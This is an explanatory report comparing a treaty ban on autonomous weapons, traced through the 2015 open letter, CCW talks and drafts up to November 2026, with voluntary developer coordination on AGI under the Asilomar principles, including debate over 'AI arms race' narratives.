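# Treaty bans and developer coordination as two models of cooperation on AI

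## What are the two models, and where did they come from?

People who worry about races in artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed two models of cooperation. In the treaty model, states accept binding rules that prohibit or restrict a technology or its use. In the developer model, the organisations that build advanced AI make voluntary commitments about how they will build it. Both models took shape in the mid-2010s, partly among the same people, but in response to worries about different technologies.

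The treaty model grew out of concern about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. A drone that searches a district for people matching a description and kills the ones it finds is an autonomous weapon, but a drone whose pilot decides when to fire is not. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with 128 parties. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks from three informal meetings to the formal expert group that states set up in 2016. The simplest example of what supporters of a ban hope to get is the CCW protocol that forbids its parties, under international law, to use laser weapons designed to blind people permanently.

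The concern behind the developer model is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single AI system able to do most intellectual work, from tax law to chemistry, at least as well as people. The fear is that whoever builds it first stands to gain so much that every team has a reason to rush its own safety checks. An early example of the developer model is the Partnership on AI, a body in which technology companies discuss common practices and which they can leave without breaking any law. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (2017), Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute cited the Partnership as a sign that companies recognised the dangers of a race, but noted that its members were mainly Western.

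### The 2015 open letter

Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, led the open letter that gave the campaign against autonomous weapons its scientific backing. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to reduce extreme large-scale risks, hosted the letter. Walsh and his co-signatories announced it on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, three months after a CCW meeting on autonomous weapons. Communications of the ACM (2015) reported that Walsh wanted the letter to "help move the UN talks along".

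The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Each qualifier narrows the demand. "Offensive" appears to leave room for defensive systems, such as ships' guns that fire automatically on incoming missiles. The letter doesn't define "meaningful human control", but it gives examples. The ban would cover armed quadcopters that hunt for people meeting pre-defined criteria, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, "for which humans make all targeting decisions". These examples settle the easy cases but leave open how to treat a weapon that picks the target and then waits a few seconds for a soldier to approve.

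The signatories argued that such weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades", and that if any major military power pushed ahead with them, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no materials that are costly or hard to obtain, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They would eventually reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords, for whom the signatories thought they would be ideal for assassinations and for killing members of one ethnic group.

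The second step is the weakest. The signatories asserted that rivals would match the first mover but gave no reason, although the history of military technology makes it a fair guess. They conceded that replacing soldiers with machines would spare the owner casualties, though it would also make going to war easier. They set that debate aside because they thought the choice between starting a race and preventing one mattered more. If anyone can build these weapons from cheap and common parts, a ban is more urgent but also harder to verify, because inspectors have no scarce material to count.

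The signatories cited other sciences as precedents. They wrote that chemists and biologists had broadly supported the agreements that prohibit chemical and biological weapons, and that most physicists had supported the treaties against space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers. AI researchers would now do the same. The motive they gave was partly professional pride and partly self-interest, since researchers did not want colleagues to "tarnish their field" and provoke a public backlash that would deprive society of AI's benefits. They did not discuss what had made the older bans work or how anyone checked that states kept them.

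More than 1,000 researchers had signed the letter by the day of its launch, according to *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*, a somewhat later copy, lists 2,274 researchers and 12,904 other endorsers, and the total has since passed 34,000. The signatories include people who ran corporate AI laboratories, such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yann LeCun of Facebook. The ban they called for would bind states, and they promised nothing about their own work. The letter's statement that "most AI researchers have no interest in building AI weapons" describes the profession and doesn't commit anyone who signed.

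### The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles

Eighteen months later the same institute brought AI researchers, company leaders and scholars from other fields to Asilomar, on the California coast, for a conference on beneficial AI. One attendee recalled in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) that the organisers wanted to cover risks "ranging from technological unemployment to drones to superintelligence", and that a UN chemical weapons inspector shared the car from the airport. The programme (Future of Life Institute, 2017) lists a session just before the conference opened, where Nick Bostrom, the philosopher best known for writing on superintelligence, spoke alongside Heather Roff and Peter Asaro, who both worked on autonomous weapons.

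The conference produced a list of 23 principles. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers drafted the list from existing reports, revised it after surveying the attendees, had small groups rework it on site, and then polled everyone on each version of each principle. Each principle on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants. A threshold that high favours wording that almost nobody can object to, which may explain why some of the principles are so general.

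Four of them matter most here, and their exact wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) repays attention:

| Number and title | Wording | Who is to act |
|---|---|---|
| 4, Research Culture | Researchers and developers should have a "culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency" | Researchers and developers |
| 5, Race Avoidance | Teams that build AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting" on safety | Development teams |
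| 18, AI Arms Race | "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided" | Nobody named |
| 23, Common Good | Any superintelligence should serve ethical ideals that are widely shared, and should benefit "all humanity rather than one state or organization" | Nobody named |

Principles 4 and 5 summarize the developer model. Principle 23, on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability), gives the model's purpose and closely follows a "common good principle" that Bostrom had proposed in 2014. Principle 18 keeps the aim of the 2015 letter but no longer mentions a ban, states or a treaty as the means of achieving it.

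Some signatories noticed that Asilomar principle 18 left open how an arms race would be avoided. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, asked, "What force does the principle have?" in an interview for *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017). He pointed out that a race takes at least two parties, so each can deny that it is racing, keep making its weapons more accurate, and tell the other to relax. Anca Dragan of Berkeley assumed that "international treaties would have to occur here". Bart Selman of Cornell wanted countries to hold discussions like those they once held about atomic and biological weapons, and warned that whether a race *can* be avoided may be a much harder question than whether it should. The treaty model is therefore present at Asilomar mostly in what people took principle 18 to imply.

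The list also contains no comparable restriction on AGI. In 2017 the same people who wanted to ban another technology were content to ask for good conduct in AGI development. The closest the list comes to a restriction is principle 22, which says that AI systems that improve or copy themselves rapidly must be subject to "strict safety and control measures" but doesn't specify who would impose them.

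The 2015 letter and the Asilomar Principles had several prominent supporters in common. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Skype's co-founder Jaan Tallinn all signed the letter, and Gizmodo named all three among the supporters of the principles. Walsh, who had led the letter, signed the principles. So did Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who, when Conn asked about principle 18, replied that his signature on the letter "says it all". Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, two co-founders of the institute that organised the principles, had also signed the letter. These names don't show how far the overlap extended among the thousands of other supporters. Signing was also a fairly light commitment. Weld signed the principles even though two of them, 18 and 19, "bothered" him.

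### Two meanings of "arms race"

The overlap made it easy to use "AI arms race" for both competition between companies and the development of AI weapons. Conn opened the article on principle 18 with a sentence that joined "the race to create increasingly powerful artificial intelligence" to governments' tests of AI in weapons, and wrote of one "AI arms race". A footnote at the end assigned lethal autonomous weapons to principle 18 and the risks of companies racing to principle 5.

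In the military sense, an arms race happens when states field weapons because their rivals do, and it has no set end point. Walsh thought one had already begun, and he was alarmed by how crude the machines were. Armies would be fielding "stupid AI", he said, that could not make the distinction between civilians and combatants that international humanitarian law (the laws of war) requires.

In the other sense, the racers are teams and the race ends when one of them wins. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already used the phrase this way, for a model "where several development teams race to build the first AI". This kind of race need not involve weapons, and the danger comes from machines that are too capable. The philosopher Susan Schneider told Conn that if the race produces superintelligent AI, "it could pose an existential risk to humanity".

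In both races, each party might prefer that everyone slow down, but none wants to slow down alone. Musk said of the companies that if a competitor races toward AI "and you don't, they will crush you", and a defence minister could say the same about drones. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene described the corporate race as a public goods problem, in which a team that cuts corners on safety raises everyone's chance of harm in order to raise its own chance of a private gain. This similarity is the best reason to think that a remedy for one race might help with the other, but the two races have different participants, who would have to give up different things.

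In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, argued that it matters whether people call AI development a race. They observed that talk of a race for strategic advantage had spread from military settings to AI development in general. They granted that this talk reflected something real, since companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced ambitious national goals. But they thought both the race narrative and an actual race carried risks, such as rewarding corner-cutting on safety and governance or making conflict more likely, so they looked for other ways to describe the development of powerful AI that would encourage collaboration. Thilo Hagendorff took up the argument in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines, and added that a race makes precaution and dialogue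 between research groups less likely whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

In *AGI*, the slides for a 2019 talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh listed separate competitions for talent, business, emerging markets and military advantage, and allowed that competition can drive innovation. By 2025, in a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he was arguing that the US–China race for global dominance began largely as a fiction. He said the actual race to AGI is between mostly American companies, and that many of those who invoke the Chinese threat profit from doing so. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on joint work with him, describes how technology firms promoted the idea of a US–China race in newspaper advertisements and congressional hearings.

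This reading is contested, and some of the evidence complicates it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also quotes journalists who reported that senior officials in the Biden administration judged every move on AI by whether it would keep China from getting ahead. At least one government, then, believed it was racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such a belief spreads, and that China, which may not be racing now, could feel compelled to start if the narrative takes hold. Contributors to a collection of Cambridge essays, covered in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, also argue that talk of a race can be self-fulfilling. The argument is plausible but very hard to test, because if China did speed up, nobody could easily tell whether its leaders were responding to American rhetoric or to American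 data centres.

### Actors, verification and precedents

The dispute over who is racing matters to the choice of model because an agreement has to bind the parties that would otherwise compete. The two models should therefore be compared first by whom they bind. States buy and field weapons, so a weapons ban has to bind states. Promises among companies at least cover the right parties if the AGI race is mainly between companies, but they leave out the parties that matter if governments are driving it. Principle 23 of the Asilomar AI Principles seems to reflect this uncertainty, since it warns against superintelligence that serves "one state or organization".

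Neither document contains much about verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it. The 2015 letter has no proposal for it, and the nearest equivalent in the Asilomar principles is the "transparency" of principle 4. Susan Craw, an AI professor, told Conn that cooperation against corner-cutting would be difficult to police "except, I suppose, by people accepting the principle". Conn identified another obstacle, which is that teams need outsiders to check their work for risks they have missed, but a company that allows this may give away its trade secrets.

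The two models also differ in their precedents. The campaign for a weapons ban could cite four earlier prohibitions, all agreements between states. The 23 principles cite none, but the choice of Asilomar as the venue was a reference to an earlier case. As GeekWire noted, a famous meeting to define the limits of biotechnology took place there in 1975. The biologists agreed to restrict their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Most were university scientists, and none had to fear, as Musk said AI companies do, that a competitor would crush them for being careful.

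## Whom would a ban on autonomous weapons bind, and which treaties was it modelled on?

A ban on autonomous weapons would bind the states that joined it. It would reach weapons companies, software firms and armed groups only through those states' laws, purchasing rules and export controls. Many of the governments that want a ban hope to add it to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has a procedure for making new rules on weapons and whose parties include the United States, Russia, China and India.

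### How the CCW makes a new rule

The Convention's restrictions on particular weapons are in its five protocols, while the main text covers matters such as how states join and how they adopt further agreements, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Protocol I is a single sentence prohibiting weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect in the body. The other four deal with mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A ban on autonomous weapons under the Convention would need a sixth protocol.

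Work on a protocol usually begins with a mandate, in which the parties decide what a group of diplomats and experts is to produce and by when. In October 2026, seven states, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed a mandate under which the group would meet for 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). The verb in a mandate matters because a group told to "consider" a subject can work on a text for years without any state having accepted that the text will become law. In November 2026 Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026).

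The expert group's chair circulates a draft and revises it after each round of comments. Observers such as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, can comment but cannot block anything. The draft from the end of 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the proviso that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any party can reopen any paragraph until the last day. In September 2026, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute to a text three years in the making. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, records the complaint.

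The parties then have to adopt the text by consensus. A decision passes only if no party objects, so a single objection blocks it. The rule extends even to small matters such as choosing the chair of the expert group, who takes office by a written procedure in which silence counts as consent, according to the GGE on LAWS (2022).

The word "consensus" does not appear in the Convention's articles, reprinted in the ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005). Under Article 8, any party may propose an additional protocol, and if a majority of the parties agrees, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots recommends this route if consensus fails. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts the threshold at 65 parties and counts 66 that had said they were ready to negotiate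 on the basis of the expert group's text. The margin is thin, and a government that is ready to negotiate may still not want to override Russia or the United States.

Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt any protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the Convention by consensus in 1980. A majority could probably force a conference to meet, but an unwilling state could argue that it could still veto the result.

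Adopting a ban would not by itself bind any state, because each state decides for itself whether to ratify. A state joining the CCW must accept at least two of its protocols but can choose which. A new protocol enters into force six months after the twentieth state accepts it. UNODA counted 126 parties to the CCW in July 2023, of which 109 had accepted the protocol on blinding lasers and 97 the one on explosive remnants of war. A state can leave on a year's notice, but if it is at war when the year runs out, its obligations last until the conflict ends.

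A reluctant state can therefore block a protocol, or let it pass and decline to join. The usual argument for consensus is that it keeps the major powers in the negotiations. India told the September 2026 meeting that the CCW is the right forum because it brings those powers together with a wider membership, and South Korea argued that rules made without them would not be practical or effective. The argument has some force, since a government is more likely to follow rules that it helped to write. The United States let the blinding laser protocol pass in 1995 and eventually ratified it in 2009. But the other states accept a weaker text to keep the major powers involved, with no promise that those powers will ratify it.

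A state that ratifies a treaty may have to change its own law. The CCW's amended protocol on mines requires parties to take legislative and other measures against violations by anyone under their jurisdiction, including criminal penalties for people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of its rules. The blinding laser protocol contains no such duty. The December 2025 draft on autonomous weapons resembles the mines protocol in this respect, since states "must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations".

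### Companies, armed groups and states that stay out

A CCW protocol would place duties on states, not companies. If a start-up sold software that recognises soldiers in drone footage, its government would have to examine whether a weapon using the software is lawful and, if it is not, refuse to buy it and stop its export. Under the December 2025 draft, states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and should review any later modification that significantly changes how a weapon selects targets. These rules would not cover the start-up if it moved to a country outside the protocol.

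Armed groups are harder to constrain. Since a 2001 amendment, the CCW's prohibitions have applied to every side in a civil war on a party's territory. UNODA describes the convention as one of very few such instruments that also seek to regulate non-state fighters. But an insurgent group that never agreed to the rules has little reason to follow them, so the practical approach is to restrict its supply of weapons. Parties to the blinding laser protocol, for example, may not transfer the weapons to "any State or non-State entity". This works for specialised military hardware, but it would work much less well for autonomous weapons if, as the 2015 open letter argued, anyone can build them from cheap and common parts.

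The letter's signatories also feared what dictators might do with such weapons, but the CCW does not apply to riots and other disturbances short of armed conflict. A police force that sent autonomous drones against protesters would therefore not breach it. New protocols may set their own scope, so negotiators could cover such uses, but the December 2025 draft dealt with armed conflict.

States that stay out also weaken the obligations of states that join. Under Article 7, if one side in a war has not accepted a protocol, the protocol still binds the belligerents that have accepted it in their relations with each other. They owe the same obligations to the outsider only if it accepts and applies the protocol's rules. For example, if two allies had given up a type of autonomous weapon and a non-party attacked them, the protocol would still stop them from using it against each other but not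 against the attacker. This is reasonable, since no army would want to fight on worse terms than its enemy. But a CCW protocol without the major military powers would restrain its members least in the wars they worry about most, and they would have a motive to keep the technology ready.

### Two tiers

Most supporters of a protocol favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The draft of December 2025, for example, prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. This would rule out using an attack drone that revised its own list of targets in flight over a city, so that its crew could not foresee what it would hit. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would stay legal, provided that the navy limited the types of target,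 the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and could switch the gun off in time.

Much of the prohibition repeats existing law, since indiscriminate weapons are already illegal whatever guides them. That makes the list easier to accept, but it also lets sceptics argue that new prohibitions are unnecessary. Russia told the September 2026 meeting that international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for additional prohibitions. Supporters can answer that general principles leave each army to judge its own weapons, and that the draft's specific limits on area and duration would make it harder for armies to skew those judgements. But most of the specific limits use "should" rather than "must", which makes them closer to advice.

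The ICRC and the campaigners want a longer list of prohibited weapons. In a working paper on a future treaty, the ICRC (2026) proposed to ban systems "designed or used to target humans directly" and to confine the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks. A bridge would not qualify, because it becomes a military objective only because of how an army uses it. Stop Killer Robots also demands a ban on anti-personnel systems, and concedes that states have not yet taken up the issue in the expert group. The ICRC's proposal would prohibit the people-hunting quadcopter from the 2015 letter outright. Under the December 2025 draft, states "should" restrict autonomous weapons to military objects, but an army that used the quadcopter against people would break the rules only if the weapon could not tell soldiers from civilians or failed some other existing legal test.

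### How much control is "meaningful"?

The 2015 letter did not define "meaningful human control", which can be read in at least three ways. On the strictest reading, a person must approve every attack. No autonomous weapon could meet that standard, because a weapon that waits for approval isn't autonomous. On a looser reading, a commander may set the kind of target, the area and the time in advance, as long as someone can still call the weapon off. On the loosest reading, it is enough that a responsible officer decided to use a weapon that engineers had tested, so even a minefield could count as being under human control.

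The Geneva drafts tend to favour limits set in advance. They use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported that delegations were still debating its meaning in September 2025. Under the December 2025 draft, a weapon counts as autonomous even if a person sets the parameters of its targets, yet setting such limits is also one way a person exercises control. This is odd but defensible, because the definition depends on what happens at the moment of attack, while control can come from decisions made hours earlier.

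The control requirement has also weakened. The November 2024 draft, as Digital Watch summarises it, prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without such control. A year later the prohibition was gone, and the text instead described control as "needed to ensure" that weapons comply with existing law. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays newspaper reports, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats deleted from the September 2026 text a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. If the reports are right, the deletion also affects control, since a commander can hardly control a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict.

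The law of war already contains vague standards. Commanders must judge whether the harm to civilians would be "excessive" compared with the military gain, and no treaty sets a numerical limit. Keeping the phrase on human control vague let governments with very different armies keep talking, and future practice could clarify it. But military manuals and court judgments have clarified the older standard somewhat over decades, and few of them address human control. Panama regretted that the September 2026 text lacked guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. Russia wanted to leave the forms and methods of control to each state. The phrase would then not restrain a government that wanted to read it loosely.

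### Blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

Supporters of a ban can point to three modern treaties on conventional weapons, which came about in different ways. States adopted the blinding laser protocol inside the CCW in 1995, and UNODA cites it as a ban that came before anyone had used the weapon. The ban is narrow, covering only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye with ordinary glasses, and it defines blindness as visual acuity below 20/200. Armies could keep their laser range-finders and go on aiming lasers at enemy optical equipment, even if this sometimes blinded a soldier by accident. The protocol prohibits the use and transfer of blinding lasers, but not their development or storage.

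The CCW restricted landmines but did not ban them. Under the 1996 amendments, anti-personnel mines must give a metal detector at least as strong a signal as eight grams of iron. At least nine in ten mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Some governments thought these limits too weak, and Canada invited them to conclude a full ban outside the CCW. They negotiated it in Oslo in 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States wanted an exception for Korea but could not get one, and it could not block the text. The treaty prohibits using, making, storing and transferring anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states joined it, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not.

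Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, followed the same course. In 2006 a CCW review conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate. Norway then started separate talks, and states adopted a ban in Dublin in 2008. About 110 states have joined, but again the United States, Russia and China have not.

The conditions that made each agreement possible differ more than campaigners sometimes suggest:

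| Condition | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable object | A laser built to blind people | A mine that a person sets off by stepping on or near it | A container that scatters small bombs |
| Injury | Easy to foresee: permanent blindness | Visible: lost limbs, often years after a war | Visible: deaths from small bombs that failed to explode at first |
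| Military value | Low | Moderate, and disputed among soldiers | High against spread-out troops and vehicles |
| Substitutes | Ordinary weapons, and lasers for other purposes | Mines that a soldier sets off, sensors, fences | Single large warheads, or a few guided small ones |

More of the major powers accepted a ban when the weapon had less military value. Opinion among soldiers also mattered. In 1996 fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban on anti-personnel mines would be militarily responsible. But three cases are few, and they differed in other ways, such as how hard the Canadian and Norwegian governments pushed. The absence of blinding lasers from later wars is also weak evidence that the protocol was effective, because armies may not have wanted them much.

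The landmine and cluster munition treaties have had some effect on those they don't bind. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop producing them, although the United States had never joined the ban. Yet in 2023 the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions from its old stocks. Stigma seems to have restrained Textron, which needed foreign customers and investors, more than it restrained the US government, which had an ally at war.

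### Do autonomous weapons meet the same conditions?

Supporters of a ban can now say that states agree on what an autonomous weapon is. In September 2026 the expert group adopted by consensus a characterisation of such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without intervention by a human operator. The American delegate welcomed it as something the group had long been unable to achieve.

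Sceptics reply that autonomy depends on software, so nobody can recognise it by looking. A drone that waits for its pilot's order can choose its own targets after a change of settings. The legal scholar Aurel Sari raises a further difficulty in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, which excluded, for instance, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery able to fire without it. The adopted wording requires only that the components operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a second system may confirm it and a third may fire, and these roles can change between attacks. Sari concludes that it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination counts as the weapon. A literal reading of "capable" could also include sensors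 that merely *might* contribute to an attack.

The blinding laser protocol is a partial answer. Lasers that blind and lasers that measure distance can use similar hardware, but states distinguished them by the purpose they were designed for. Limits on area, duration and type of target also apply to how an army uses a weapon, so they don't depend on what counts as part of the weapon. However, an expert can tell something about a laser's purpose from its power and optics, whereas a change to a drone's software may leave no outward trace, which makes any rule about it harder to check.

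Advocates of a ban are also in a weaker position because autonomous weapons cause no distinctive injury. Blinding lasers and landmines caused, or threatened, kinds of harm that people could recognise, whereas a person killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as one killed by a piloted drone. Campaigners object mainly to the absence of a human decision, which a photograph cannot show. Løvold mentions reports from August 2026 of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Such cases may give the campaign the kind of victims that the mine and cluster munition campaigns had, but someone would first have to establish that the drone was choosing its own targets at the time.

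The sceptics' strongest argument is probably military value. The obvious substitute for an autonomous weapon is a piloted drone, but it depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam, and autonomy is most useful when that link fails. India warned against stigmatising new technology, and Russia's delegate spoke of big advantages, including a smaller harmful impact in terms of international humanitarian law. The 2008 cluster munition treaty lends this humanitarian argument some support, because its drafters treated the ability to find a target as part of what makes a weapon less indiscriminate. They exempted munitions with fewer than ten small bombs if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic safeguards that destroy or disable it if it fails to explode.

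Advocates can reply that these munitions search a small area for a short time, and that a two-tier treaty would keep comparable weapons and missile defences legal. Commanders also have selfish reasons to avoid a weapon that nobody can predict. This is a good defence of the December 2025 draft, but it is much less persuasive for the wider ban that the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots seek, because autonomous drones that hunt soldiers are among the weapons an army short of soldiers would most want.

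The relevant precedent has also changed since 2015. The signatories of that year's open letter could cite the ban on blinding lasers and hope to stop autonomous weapons before armies fielded them. By September 2026, countries were already developing and using weapons able to select targets themselves, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). States banned landmines and cluster munitions after decades of use, so use alone does not rule out a treaty. But they agreed both bans outside the CCW and without the leading military powers.

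Stop Killer Robots argues that states which still value international law must go ahead even if others refuse. South Africa, which also wants negotiations, has warned that moving the subject to other forums would deepen divisions. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined it. Most members stayed, but the five that left were the ones that thought they might soon need the weapon. A ban on autonomous weapons without Russia would put the same states in the same position.

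## What have the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons produced?

By December 2026, the talks had produced 11 guiding principles, a non-binding text on what rules for autonomous weapons might contain, and a mandate to write, by 2028, an instrument that may or may not become law. They had not produced a protocol, and the states that want one had just failed to get a mandate to negotiate it.

### From informal meetings to a draft

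In 2013 the parties to the CCW agreed that their chairperson should hold informal expert talks on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch. The experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and reported to the parties. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) confirms that the Fifth Review Conference, one of the larger CCW meetings held about every five years, set up the expert group in December 2016. Every party may take part in the group, so any state that could block a protocol can also block the group's reports.

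The group's first substantial product was a list of 11 guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019. Under them, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should check that new weapons are lawful and keep them away from terrorists, but their policies should not hold back peaceful uses of the technology. Accepting the principles would not require a government to give up any weapon it had planned to build.

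The parties went further in November 2023, when they asked the group to "consider and formulate" a set of elements for an instrument, meaning a list of what an agreement might contain. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) reproduces this decision, which left open what kind of instrument it would be. Supporters of a treaty could take the word "instrument" as a sign that the work was heading towards one, though sceptics could point out that the parties had not decided whether the instrument would be binding.

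Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, had 30 days of formal meetings over three years. He circulated a first draft in 2024 and revised it after each round. The parties to the CCW held their annual meeting informally that November. Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that they did so because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the other parties restricted observers' participation.

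At the start of the March 2026 session, just over 40 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text. By the end of the week more than 70 had, mainly because a group of African states joined, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. In the same week the United States refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Some delegations argued that concepts like human control did not appear in existing humanitarian law. Pakistan answered that safeguards should be judged by whether they meet the challenges of this century, not by whether their wording is already in a treaty.

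### The text of 4 September 2026

The group adopted its report on the evening of its last day, after the chair suspended the formal session and proposed to "stop the clock". The report characterises autonomous weapons and affirms that humanitarian law applies to them and that people stay accountable for what they do. It requires control and human judgement in their use so that armies comply with the law, and lists measures to reduce risks, including bias, over a weapon's life.

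The chair read his understanding of the characterisation into the record before the group adopted it. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, the characterisation depends on what a system is capable of doing. The group had considered proposals based on the purpose a weapon was designed for, which is the test in the blinding laser protocol, but did not adopt them. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the characterisation by calling an armed drone a reconnaissance tool. The chair also explained an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets". It applies if the people planning an attack pick out one particular column of tanks, but a weapon that is set to look for tanks and selects which ones to hit counts as autonomous.

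A week later, at the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, delegations listed what the text had lost. According to the United Nations transcript, Brazil complained that references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which had appeared in every earlier version, were gone. Ireland regretted the loss of the role of ethical perspectives and the legal review of weapons after modification, and Norway that of a requirement that a human authorise material changes to a weapon's mission and targets. Brazil and the ICRC both said the text had also dropped the December 2025 draft's prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit.

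Delegations disagreed on whether the text still contained the two-tier approach. Spain and France thought that it did, and France spoke of "clear prohibitions". Brazil found the language on prohibitions diluted, and Cuba regretted that the text failed to reflect the approach. They may all be right in a sense, since a text can keep separate headings for prohibited and regulated weapons but prohibit very little that is not already illegal.

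In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) cited two diplomatic sources who said that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions to a draft that most countries supported. A senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over six months. Two diplomats said the United States had formally asked at least six governments for their backing, though one of those two saw this as a sign that it was trying to reach consensus. These accounts are anonymous, but they fit Austria's public complaint about last-minute changes by a few delegations.

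Even the word "must", which remained in several paragraphs, has an uncertain meaning. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that each "must" only reflects duties a state already has under the treaties it has joined. Turkey is not a party to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review new weapons, so on its reading, the paragraph on legal reviews gives it no new duty to conduct them. Turkey also stated for the record that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

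Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down". The ICRC's delegate regretted that it mostly restated general rules and gave no specific guidance to those who develop and use the weapons, but thought it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Germany's delegate had also wanted more, but said that "after a few nights rest" it looked like an excellent result, given how many ways the process could have failed. Both the criticism and the praise are reasonable, because the text does little to restrain armies but Russia and the United States had accepted it, and supporters of a treaty hoped to use it in November.

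### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The expert group recommended that the Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026, endorse the elements and decide by consensus what the group should do next. The second recommendation led to a dispute over a few words.

Supporters of a treaty proposed two versions of a mandate, either of which would have committed the parties to "negotiate" a "protocol", which in the CCW means a treaty. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed the one-year schedule that would have produced a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of two years and a draft protocol by 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

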